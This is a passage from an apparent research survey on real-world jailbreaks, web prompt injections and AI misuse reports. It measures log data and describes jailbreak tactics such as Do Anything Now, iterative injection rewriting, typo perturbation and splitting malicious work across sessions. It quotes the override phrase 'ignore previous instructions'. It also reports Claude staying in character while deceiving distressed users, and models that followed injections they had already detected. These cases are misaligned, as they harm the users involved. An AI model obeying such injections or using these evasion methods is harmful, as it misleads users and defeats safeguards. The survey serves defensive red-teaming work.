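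They then applied twelve measures of complexity to the users' messages, including length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty and how far a program could compress the text. To compare two groups on a measure, they used Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

Here X is the score of a random message from one group and Y is the score of a random message from the other. Suppose three jailbreaks have 40, 60 and 90 words and three ordinary messages have 30, 50 and 80. The jailbreak is longer in six of the nine possible pairs and shorter in three, so delta is (6 − 3)/9, or 0.33. A delta of 1 would mean that every jailbreak is longer than every ordinary message, and a delta of 0 would mean that neither group tends to be longer.

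Across 36 comparisons (twelve measures for each of three pairs of groups), the mean delta was 0.016. With no ties, that is a split of 50.8 to 49.2 percent. The mean slightly understates the differences because positive and negative deltas cancel out. The standard deviation was 0.085, so a typical delta was about 0.09 in either direction, still below the researchers' 0.15 threshold for a negligible difference. Only three comparisons exceeded that threshold, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. The largest delta was 0.20, for message length.

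#### What the toxicity score counts

These small differences are hard to interpret because the definition ignores how the user got the reply. A conversation in which someone asks an unguarded model for an obscene story in plain words and gets one counts as a successful jailbreak, while one in which someone uses an elaborate role-play to obtain a phishing email in polite business English counts as normal. Creo and colleagues chose this definition because intent is hard to measure in logs, but it means that they mostly compared toxic conversations with other conversations.

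Zeng and colleagues searched LMSYS-Chat-1M for phrases typical of jailbreaks, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and found them in 0.43 percent of user messages. The moderation filter flagged 3.65 percent. Even if it had flagged every message with a jailbreak phrase, these would make up less than an eighth of the flagged messages. It misses many of them, because an order to ignore instructions contains nothing toxic. The phrase list misses jailbreaks worded differently, so the true share could be higher. Still, most messages flagged for toxicity are probably plain requests, so there is little reason to expect them to be complicated.

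People can label toxicity and jailbreaking separately. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes ToxicChat, a smaller set of real conversations with a label for each. Repeating the complexity comparison with jailbreaking labels would be a better test, though labelling two million conversations by hand would be impractical.

The sample also mixes tests with real use. Two of the six collections come from red-teaming contests at DEF CON in 2023 and 2024. These two hold only 3.5 percent of the conversations in the six collections, but Creo and colleagues set the same sampling target for each collection, so the contests could make up as much as a third of the sample. Some goals at the 2023 contest, such as getting a wrong answer to a maths problem, involved nothing toxic, so successful attacks of this kind would mostly count as normal conversations. Conversation length also differed between the two contests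 by a delta of 0.45, more than twice the largest difference between jailbreaks and normal conversations. Such measures may depend more on the task people were given than on whether they were attacking.

#### The supposed ceiling

Creo and colleagues' data don't support their inference that human ingenuity sets a ceiling on jailbreaks, that users are "stuck" below it, and that defenders therefore don't face an endless arms race. They measured wording, and an ingenious attack can use simple words, as when Microsoft's testers put instructions on top of a picture.

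Attackers may also have stayed at the same level of sophistication because their existing jailbreaks often worked. Several popular ones in WildChat succeeded more than half the time. WildChat provides the only evidence on change over time, and it ends in spring 2024.

The statistical argument for a ceiling on complexity is also weak. The researchers found that complexity never followed a power law, a kind of distribution in which extreme values are fairly common, and they took this as a sign of natural limits. But the exponential and lognormal distributions they compared it with have no maximum either. Extreme values are rarer in those distributions, but a rare, sophisticated attack may do the most harm.

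Their finding about replies is more convincing. In WildChat, ChatGPT's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, although users' messages hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues saw the same drop and attribute it mainly to an update OpenAI released on 27 June.

#### Many tactics in simple language

The two studies are compatible. One counts tactics in prompts that got a model to misbehave, which make up under 1 percent of the logged conversations. The other measures wording in conversations selected for toxicity. A prompt can contain six tactics and still be easy to read. One of the most popular jailbreaks in WildChat gives the model a new name, declares it free of rules, forbids warnings and specifies how each reply should begin. Each tactic takes a sentence or two of ordinary English, so adding another mainly makes the prompt longer, and length is where Creo and colleagues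 found their largest difference. A red team that wants to imitate these users should therefore try many combinations of simple tactics before spending much time on sophisticated wording.

### Copied prompts and the people who write them

Many users don't write their own jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that many of those in WildChat were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The seven most prominent together occur 9,845 times. Do Anything Now, which tells the model to play a character without restrictions, had the most users (531) and was used 2,337 times. Fewer people (211) used Narotica, a prompt for erotic stories, but they used it 3,903 times. Replies to Narotica were toxic 62 percent of the time, and replies to Do Anything Now 16 percent. The figure for Do Anything Now may understate how well the prompt worked, because people could use it to ask for things that aren't toxic.

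Zeng and colleagues found similar repetition in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where only 2,199 of 6,403 messages with jailbreak phrases were distinct. The duplicates should stay in an estimate of how often people try a given attack on a system, but they would inflate a count of how many kinds of attack people know.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, studied where such prompts come from. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted on Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. At least 803 accounts posted these jailbreaks, and 79 percent of those accounts did so only once. But 28 accounts kept revising and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. A few persistent users seem to supply many casual ones, which is another reason to doubt that the typical message in a log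 shows the most ingenious attacks people can devise.

Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording and found 131 families, only eleven of which had nine or more members. The number of families isn't comparable to the 5,688 clusters from the logs, because each family groups whole prompts, and a prompt may combine several tactics.

Jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or parts of words), one and a half times as long as other shared prompts. They grew longer over the year, with peaks in the three months when OpenAI released updated models. Their writers seem to have been adapting to new defences, although longer prompts did not work significantly better.

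Shen and colleagues tested five jailbreaks from each of the eleven largest families by combining them with 390 forbidden questions. They repeated the test on three versions of GPT-3.5. The table shows how often the model answered the questions.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Without a jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
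| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

By November, the model was less likely to answer a question with a typical jailbreak in front of it than a plain question. Some of the questions asked for legal or financial advice, which the model often gave freely. It even refused to say what one plus one is when one of these jailbreaks came first. Apparently, either the model had learned to recognise the prompts or OpenAI had put a filter in front of it. When the researchers put typos in 10 percent of the words, the best jailbreak worked 85.7 percent of the time. A red team that reused the old prompts word for word would have missed this weakness.

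The collection also has gaps. Some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the prompt websites, so researchers who watched only the websites would have missed it for that long.

Surveys can find people who jailbreak chatbots but never post anything. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 28 percent of participants said they had deliberately jailbroken a chatbot. They were more often men, slightly younger, and more confident in their knowledge of chatbots than the other participants. After correcting for false matches, Zeng and colleagues estimated that only 0.35 percent of messages contained jailbreak phrases. Both figures could be right, because someone who tried a jailbreak once out of curiosity counts as a jailbreaker in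 a survey but adds only one message to a log.

### A Korean companion chatbot

Most of this evidence concerns general assistants and largely English prompts. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses screenshots, posted on a fan forum, of users' conversations with Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot in the character of a female student. Luda became popular in early 2021, well before ChatGPT, and its makers withdrew it for a long period after users led it to produce hate speech. In an earlier study, three Korean speakers had labelled the purpose of each conversation, and Choi and colleagues kept the 609 on which the labellers could agree.

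| Purpose | Conversations |
|---|---|
| No test, just talk | 300 |
| Technical test | 109 |
| Opinions on social issues | 70 |
| Dating simulation or "taming" | 59 |
| Hate speech or sexual harassment | 51 |
| Extracting private information | 20 |

"Taming" means treating the chatbot as a sexual object and training it to respond as the user likes. AdvBench's single requests include nothing like it. Taming can also be hard to see in any one message, because the user shapes the character's behaviour over the whole conversation. A red team that tested Luda as if it were an assistant would probably have missed it.

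When GPT-4 chose among the six purposes, its labels matched the human ones only 38 percent of the time, and it often labelled as a test what people had labelled as casual talk. The human labellers also disagreed with each other fairly often. Since people tend to post conversations that are funny or shocking, the table can't show how common taming was among all of Luda's users. It does show that an attack can depend on what the product is for, and that English logs of general assistants may contain few examples of such an attack.

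### Newer logs and newer models

Researchers have more recent logs, but these are less useful for studying attacks. WildChat now has a larger edition that runs to July 2025. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), about 90 percent of its conversations used GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini, so it covers later models than the original. However, its publishers removed 1.54 million toxic conversations, probably including many of the jailbreaks, from the openly available version, which has 3.2 million. The larger edition is also very repetitive. A filter for repeated phrases cut one set of about a million English conversations to fewer than 250,000. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily traffic late in the period and leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the activity that doesn't look like conversation.

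ShareChat is a collection of conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Claude shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). Unlike WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, it covers ordinary commercial products. But users chose what to share, and they are unlikely to publish a conversation in which they obtained working malware. *ShareChat* (2025) reports toxic user messages in 6.8 to 9.7 percent of conversations, depending on the detector. The rates were highest for Grok (11 to 13 percent) and lowest for the search service Perplexity (3 to 4 percent). Like the figures from LMSYS-Chat-1M, these suggest that each product has its own mix of users and requests.

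The tactics from the 2023 and 2024 logs still work. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) again combined them at random with harmful requests and made 10,000 attempts on each of three open models. The attacks succeeded in 25.2 percent of attempts on Mistral-7B, 18.3 percent on Llama-3.3-70B and 8.8 percent on Llama-3-70B. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reported 95 percent for a Mistral model of the same size, but that figure is the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded, rather than the share of attempts.

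When Zymet and colleagues added a small program that learned which combinations worked on each model, the rates rose to between 45 and 57 percent. Combining the tactics at random had therefore understated what an attacker could do with them. All three targets date from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI's changes to GPT-3.5 in 2023 show that a developer can quickly make a set of known prompts useless, at least until somebody rewords them.

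## Prompt injections found on real web pages

Indirect prompt injections rarely appear in chat logs, but anyone can search public web pages for them. Web pages therefore allow the most direct comparison of any source between the attacks people have launched and the ones researchers invent.

### Searching the archive

In April 2026, Google published a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Software first picked out pages with wording known from prompt injections, such as "if you are an AI" or an order to ignore earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. The last two steps were needed because most of the pages picked out by the software were research papers, blog posts and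 security articles about prompt injection.

Google did not say how many injections it found, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives counts. It searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers, helped by software that grouped similar cases, confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Those pages came from only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a website).

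The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 on 2,042 hosts. These cases help show what injections look like but not how common they are, because the researchers retrieved only responses that contained one of their search phrases.

### What people plant, and why

Most of the injections that Google found fall into four harmless or self-interested categories. Some are pranks. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes one that instructs AI assistants to tweet like a bird. Others are instructions to add useful context to a summary of the page, or to recommend the site's owner over competitors. The fourth category is meant to keep AI systems away, and one site does this by sending them to a page that never finishes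 loading.

The remaining two categories are malicious. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, but Google's example was a website author's experiment. Others were meant to make the AI system delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thinks is unlikely to work.

Khodayari and colleagues found a similar range of purposes. An injection with several purposes appears more than once in the table.

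| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The researchers class disruption as offensive, but nearly all of it tells the AI system to produce nonsense, such as a list of random numbers. A site owner who does this to a program that copies her pages without permission would probably call it self-defence. The host counts support her view, because they imply that at least 1,617 of the collection's 2,042 hosts contain both disruptive and protective injections.

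Site operators planted 78.4 percent of the injections on their own sites. Another 20.1 percent were in material that a site publishes for others, such as job advertisements, and 1.4 percent were in comments and other contributions from users. In benchmarks, an outsider usually slips instructions into a message or page that the user has reason to trust. That seems to be much rarer on the public web than a dispute between a site's owner and the companies whose programs read the site.

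The wording is also repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections into 363 templates, and 54 account for 95 percent of all cases. The most common, a request for random numbers, occurs 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another occurs 1,463 times on two hosts. A third template occurs on 1,018 hosts, almost always once per host, which suggests that a single operator or a shared piece of software put it there. If so, one person's decision put injections on half the hosts in the collection. The number of people who plant injections may therefore be far smaller than 15,387.

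### Are there any advanced attacks?

Google did not see significant numbers of advanced attacks, even though attackers could have copied the prompts for stealing data that researchers published in 2025. It concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale.

Malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It is hard to know how much this matters without the underlying counts, since the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive's contents also change from month to month, which could account for part of the increase.

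Security companies have reported more serious cases. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks described 22 techniques it had seen in use. One page, a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses", contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The attackers wrote some instructions in several languages, split some into fragments, and had the browser assemble others only after the page loaded. A search for familiar phrases in an archived copy would miss many of these instructions. Palo Alto Networks knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a real AI reviewer.

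Most of the company's other detections were simpler. In 85.2 percent of them, the attacker used social engineering, such as claiming special authority. The most common aim was to make the AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6 percent), followed by destroying data (14.2 percent). The company gives no totals, so its report shows that elaborate attacks exist but not how common they are.

In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a scam aimed at AI agents that write software. A website posed as documentation for a programming library. Hidden text told the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 licence, and visible text offered human programmers the same deal. The cryptocurrency account named on the page had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, so there is no evidence that any AI agent paid.

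Zscaler linked the scam to nine similar websites. Palo Alto Networks also reported one of these, a fake blog about running that tries to make AI agents buy shoes. The two companies therefore seem to have found the same attacker at least once, so adding their cases together would overstate the number of attackers.

### How often they work as written

Khodayari and colleagues tested a random sample of 100 injections, each worded differently. They asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them and gave each model every page in four formats, making 5,200 trials. The table shows how often the models followed the injection and how often they failed to produce a usable reply.

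| Format | What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, without the page's code | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | An outline of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The code and the technical headers sent with it | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate for any group of models was 8 percent, for small open models that received plain text. About 87 percent of the injections in the collection are invisible to a person looking at the page, for example because they are white text on a white background. The page's code includes the formatting that hides the text, which may help a model recognise the injection as suspicious. Converting the page to plain text removes that formatting, so the injection looks like any other sentence.

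Many of the failures happened because the page's code was too long for the model. Leaving out the failed trials would raise the rates for HTML and raw responses only to about 1.4 and 0.3 percent, so these failures don't explain why plain text was riskier. About half of the injections in the collection are in the headers, which only the raw response includes, so in some of the other trials the model may never have received the injection.

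A model that only writes summaries also can't do much damage. Zscaler therefore built an agent that could browse and make payments, and sent it to the page with the $3 licence. The agent had no spending limit, but no real money was involved. Four of the 26 models tested in the agent paid. In a second test, the models had to judge whether a fake copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, was genuine. The copy contained hidden text saying it was the official site. Two of the 26 models believed it was genuine in one of the test conditions, but none did when they could compare it with the real site.

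The four models that paid are 15 percent of those tested. This can't be compared with the 8 percent in the summarising experiment, because the first figure is a share of models on a single page and the second is a share of trials across a hundred injections. But both experiments used published injections unchanged, and most models ignored them in both.

### From real pages to a test

The harm an injection does also depends on whether any AI system reads it. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with pages that a browser agent, an AI system that visits websites on a user's behalf, had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Some of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet. The study used real pages partly because invented injections may differ from the ones an agent encounters. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues,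 2026) examined nine earlier benchmarks and found that most cover only a small part of the variation among prompt injections.

Chen and colleagues collected 1,152,315 pages that had either set off the agent's injection detector or matched one of 25 text patterns. They removed duplicates and masked personal information. Three AI models then voted twice each on whether a page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task, and 58,036 pages, 5.3 percent of those remaining, received at least four of the six votes. The share of everything the agent read must be much lower, since these pages were already suspicious.

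Another model replaced names, brands and other identifying details on each page but left the injection unchanged. The researchers made two versions of every page, one with the injection and one without, so that a detector could not succeed just by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer. After further checks, they had 32,187 pairs based on real injections, and they added 6,488 from BrowseSafe, their earlier benchmark.

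### The same injections after revision

Chen and colleagues then took 1,024 tasks from this collection and gave them to agents built on seven models. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed copy of the websites, files and messages it needed. On the first attempt, the page contained the original injection. After each failed attempt, one AI model analyzed what the agent had done and explained the failure, and another rewrote the injection. The second model could change the injection's wording, format and place on the page, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. Attempts stopped when an injection succeeded or after 64 tries.

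The table shows the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded. In the last two columns, the attacker wanted either to change what the agent told its user or to make the agent change something, for example by sending a message.

| Model | Original | Revised, all goals | Revised, change the answer | Revised, change something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
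| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The average rises from 1.9 to 78.79 percent, and the ranking of the models changes. Kimi K2 resisted the original injections better than Sonnet 5 did, but it was the most vulnerable of the seven once the attacker could revise them. A company that chose between these two models by replaying observed attacks would have picked Kimi K2, which is worse at resisting a determined attacker.

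#### Is it the rewriting or the repetition?

The original injection had one attempt and the revised ones up to 63 more, so some of the increase could come from trying again. Chen and colleagues don't report a run in which they repeated the original injection 64 times, but the most that repetition alone could achieve is easy to calculate. If an unchanged injection succeeds on a share p of tasks at the first attempt, the share on which it succeeds at least once in n independent attempts is at most

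1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The success rate from repeating the original injection reaches this maximum only if every task is equally vulnerable. For GPT-5.5, where p is 0.49 percent, 64 attempts would succeed on at most 27 percent of tasks. For Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, the maximum is about 32 percent. The measured rates for these three models were 65, 79 and 95 percent, so rewriting the injection must have made a large difference. It must also have done so for Flash-Lite, where eight attempts with the original injection could have succeeded on at most 28 percent of tasks, but eight attempts with rewriting succeeded on 79 percent.

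For Sonnet 5, the formula gives a maximum of 73 percent, well above the measured 31 percent, so repetition alone could explain the whole increase. This seems unlikely, because some tasks are usually much easier to attack than others, but the published figures don't rule it out.

#### Could a real attacker do this?

The attacker in this experiment knew the user's task, which the owner of a malicious website usually doesn't. It could also read what the agent did after each attempt and restart the same visit any number of times. A real website owner can do neither, and the agent may never come back.

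The page's owner could still test an injection before publishing it, since anyone can pay to use most of these models, build a simple agent and revise the injection against it. Testing need not take long. The attacks on Flash-Lite used an average of fewer than ten attempts per task, even with every failure counted as 64 attempts. But the owner can't easily copy the product around the model, including its private instructions and any detector that screens pages first.

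To test what such a detector adds, Chen and colleagues trained a small model called BrowseSafe-Guard on their pairs of pages. In a test where half the pages contained an injection, it classified 98.3 percent of pages correctly from their HTML, compared with 91.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models. BrowseSafe-Guard had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection as the test pages.

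When BrowseSafe-Guard screened pages for Flash-Lite, it blocked 94.5 percent of those with the original injections. The revised attacks still succeeded on 84 percent of tasks, compared with 94 percent without the detector, and the average number of attempts rose from about 10 to 17. A detector can therefore stop nearly all already published attacks but only slow down an attacker who keeps revising. Nasr and colleagues found similar results when they adapted their attacks to twelve published defences.

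The detector also makes agents worse at ordinary tasks. With it, Flash-Lite completed 91 percent of its tasks on clean pages, down from 98 percent. Even on HTML, where BrowseSafe-Guard did best, it wrongly flagged 1.35 percent of clean pages. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections in about eight of every million pages in Common Crawl. If an agent read a million of those pages at random, the detector would block about 13,500 clean pages, and only about eight pages would contain a confirmed injection.

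Asking an agent's model to watch for injections may not stop it from following them. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to check for injections and once as part of a task. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it had identified that injection during the check.

### Low use, high capability

The low success rate of observed injections indicates how much danger an agent faces from what is on the web now, while the high success rate of revised ones indicates how much it would face from a more careful attacker.

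As a rough calculation, suppose eight in every million random pages an agent reads contain injections. If these succeed 1.9 percent of the time, the average for the original injections in the sandbox, the agent will follow one about every six and a half million pages. If the owners of those pages revised their injections and succeeded 78.79 percent of the time, the agent would follow about six per million pages, roughly forty times as many, without any new attackers. The calculation combines two collections that differ in many ways, so only the size of the increase means much.

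In the short run, filtering out a few dozen familiar templates would remove most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, but it would do little against an attacker who rewrites the templates.

It is less clear why so few people have taken that trouble. Google suggests that attackers used to find prompt injection difficult, and that AI systems often failed to carry out the harmful action even after a successful attack. It expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers use AI to automate their work. The experiment on revision suggests that writing a better injection already takes little effort. If so, the main obstacle for attackers may be that too few agents with access to money or secrets visit their pages. That would change quickly if more people let agents shop and read their email.

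### What the searches miss

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 percent of the injections they found tell the model to drop its current task and do something else. Many of their search phrases were versions of "ignore previous instructions", so the method favoured this result. It probably also made the collection look more repetitive than injections on the web as a whole. The researchers describe their count as a lower bound, since they could have missed disguised text, text in other languages and instructions inside images.

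In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) tested phrase searching on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. They searched a month of posts for 3,721 phrases. After they removed posts by review tools and project owners, 123 candidates remained. Of these, 116 were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection or using ordinary English. They then searched instead for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to AI agents. This method doesn't depend on the wording, but it misses injections in plain view.

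The researchers confirmed 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI systems among 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub. Two thirds of these were notes that projects had left for their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. Attacks on GitHub also seem to be rare, even though agents working there often hold valuable passwords and access keys.

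More than half of the 43 attacks targeted the agents that a project uses to sort bug reports, review code or run tests, and about one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields. In July 2026, for example, somebody filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project and hid instructions in it for the agent that looks for duplicate reports. The instructions were to expose an access key using one of the agent's real tools, so the attacker had evidently studied the project. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five models, one small model carried out 19 percent of them. None worked after the researchers took the simple precaution of removing the hidden comments.

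#### Private documents and social media

Injections may be more common on pages that require a login, few of which are in Common Crawl. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 job applicants' résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. About 1 percent contained hidden text meant to influence an AI system. More than 90 percent of these injections contained no instructions and only added material such as skills the applicant wanted the software to find. That is closer to keyword stuffing than to taking control of a model, and a search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would not find it. Even if only one résumé in a thousand contains instructions, the rate is more than a hundred times that of the web pages in Common Crawl. Applicants know that software may well read their résumés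 and that an injection could help them get a job, while the owner of a web page can rarely count on an AI system reading the page or on gaining anything if it does.

Chen and colleagues could see some places that a web archive can't, because the browser agent went wherever its users sent it. About a quarter of their 32,187 real injections came from shared documents, social media or email. The real injections also seem to have more serious purposes. Of all 38,675 pairs, 6,887 have an injection that tries to steal data. At least 399 of those must come from real pages, because only 6,488 pairs are older ones. That is at least 1.2 percent of the real injections, compared with less than 0.1 percent in the collection by Khodayari and colleagues. The two groups used different definitions, and one used AI models to judge the injections while the other used people, but the gap is wide enough to suggest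 that studying only the public web understates how serious injections are.

*BrowseSafe++* also has gaps. Its pages come from the users of one product, and it misses any injection that escaped both the product's detector and the 25 text patterns. It doesn't record who wrote each injection, so it could count a security researcher's demonstration as a real attack. The researchers required every injection to appear in a screenshot as well as in the code, and moved any that didn't to another part of the page. The collection is therefore unsuitable for estimating how many attackers hide their text, and it excludes injections in the HTTP headers that site owners favour.

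New kinds of injection kept appearing on the pages the agent read, though more slowly. Chen and colleagues classified each injection by its method, its place on the page and its goal. They had seen 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026. Only 19 of the 3,761 distinct injections from the last quarter introduced a new combination. Most of the later attacks were therefore variations on known kinds, but a test fixed at the end of 2025 would have left out 133 combinations that the agent later encountered.

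On social media, other kinds of manipulation may matter more than planted instructions. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied nine days of posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Social engineering made up 31.9 percent of the attacks they identified, and prompt injection made up 3.7 percent. These shares may not hold for social networks that people use.

A malicious website can also show its injection only to AI agents and send all other visitors, including Common Crawl's software, a harmless page. Khodayari and colleagues say that their method would not detect this. An attacker who has revised an injection to work against a particular agent has more reason than a prankster to hide it this way. The scarcity of advanced attacks in the archive is therefore good evidence that pranksters and site owners rarely use them, but much weaker evidence that skilled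 criminals rarely do.

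## What misuse reports and incidents show

Misuse reports describe how people used AI systems to do harm or attempt it. They can show which parts of the attack surface abusers relied on, and whether a test that only sends prompts to a model would have covered those parts.

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google researchers, covers 191 cases that news outlets, blogs and social media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten cases, people misused what an AI system can do, such as cloning a voice. The rest were attacks on the system itself, such as jailbreaks.

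Attacks on AI systems appear 30 times in the tally of tactics, and 28 of these were research demonstrations, including all 11 prompt injections and all 4 jailbreaks. The other two, neither of which involved prompting a company's chatbot, were a tool that lets artists alter their pictures to spoil any model trained on them and a chatbot built to answer without restrictions.

Most of the misuse took little technical skill. The most common tactic was to impersonate a real person, usually with a cloned voice or a fake video. In one case, scammers posed as a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and persuaded the worker to transfer $25 million. Marchal and colleagues counted 258 combinations of tactic and medium, and only 78 involved text, so tests of a text chatbot would have been of little relevance to most of this misuse.

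Press reports are a poor source on jailbreaks, however. A journalist sees the fake video but not the requests that produced it. Even if the scammers had needed a jailbreak to make the video, the case would probably still count as misuse of an ability. Marchal and colleagues list search terms that include "deepfake", "fake" and "victim" but not "jailbreak", and they acknowledge that attacks on models may often go unreported. The WildChat logs from almost the same period contain thousands of copied jailbreaks, so jailbreaks were evidently common, but few led to harm that made the news.

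### Five cases from 2026

The companies that run the models can see the requests. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud, propaganda and weapons. The table describes five of these operations.

| Who acted | What they asked for | How they got access | Safeguards in the way | How Anthropic found them |
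|---|---|---|---|---|
| A French-speaking hacktivist | Tools and agents for breaking into political organisations | Stolen keys | None reported | Not stated |
| An Iranian malware developer | Parts of a spying toolkit | Free accounts | Refusals | Not stated |
| A dating-app studio in China | Conversation in the role of a romantic match | Resellers | Regional block | Not stated |
| A platform for biologists in a blocked region | Help with research on dangerous viruses | Resellers, fake accounts and a US relay | Regional block and biology filter | The filter blocked a grant application |
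| A Kenyan marketer | Political posts in batches of 50 | One account | None reported | A tip from OpenAI |

In three of the cases, Anthropic doesn't mention any refusal that the actor had to overcome. The Iranian developer got around refusals by dividing up the work, and the biology platform sent refused requests to another company's model.

### Requests that look ordinary

The dating-app studio ran more than 20 apps that promised human matches. Claude played the characters behind about three quarters of the profiles. The rest belonged to real people, whom the studio paid partly to make live video calls, which Claude could not do. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of the AI characters talked with at least 25,000 people. These users had to pay for more messages once they used up their allowance.

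The studio's instructions to the model read like those of any companion app, and Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the payments were visible within a single exchange. A prompt-level test would probably have treated the instructions as harmless role-play, but it could still have found part of the problem. The instructions told the characters never to admit that they were automated, and some users told the characters about a serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A tester could set up that situation, though probably not in one message. The characters sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or up to 94 for each person.

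The Kenyan marketer asked for posts that praised a minister or attacked the opposition while looking like spontaneous public opinion, and used the same template, word for word, to promote shops. A tester could easily have included such a request, but a model that refused it would also have refused a lot of ordinary, if dubious, marketing.

A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for supplier searches, tender documents and requests for quotations, likely for customers in the Russian government and defence industry. Each of these requests looked mundane, but the manager also had Claude write briefings explaining how the purchases would get round European trade controls. A filter that judged one request at a time would have let most of them through, although anyone who read all the requests together would have understood their purpose.

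### Harmful work in harmless pieces

The Iranian developer's case shows how a good test result can mislead. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, so a red team that sent only such requests would have reported a refusal rate of about 90 percent. But the developer also split the project into web-development tasks that were harmless on their own, and spread them over later, smaller sessions. The safeguards caught these tasks less consistently. The toolkit that the developer built with Claude's help could record victims' keystrokes and capture their screens.

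A group in northern Yemen used the same method for a more dangerous purpose, having Claude write and tune software to guide a rocket. Several copies of the model acted as programmer, researcher and reviewer. The group hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no session revealed the whole plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

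Repeated requests make this method more effective than the success rate for one request suggests. Suppose a project has ten harmless-looking parts and the model helps with each part 90 percent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting all ten parts on the first try is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If the developer can ask twice for each part, the chance rises to 99 percent for any one part and about 90 percent for all ten.

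Scoring whole conversations, as Scale recommends, would not have been enough to cover these cases, because the Yemeni group worked across many sessions and the Iranian developer also used accounts in 16 separate organisations. A test would have to include the monitoring that connects activity across sessions and accounts.

### Pretexts and second attempts

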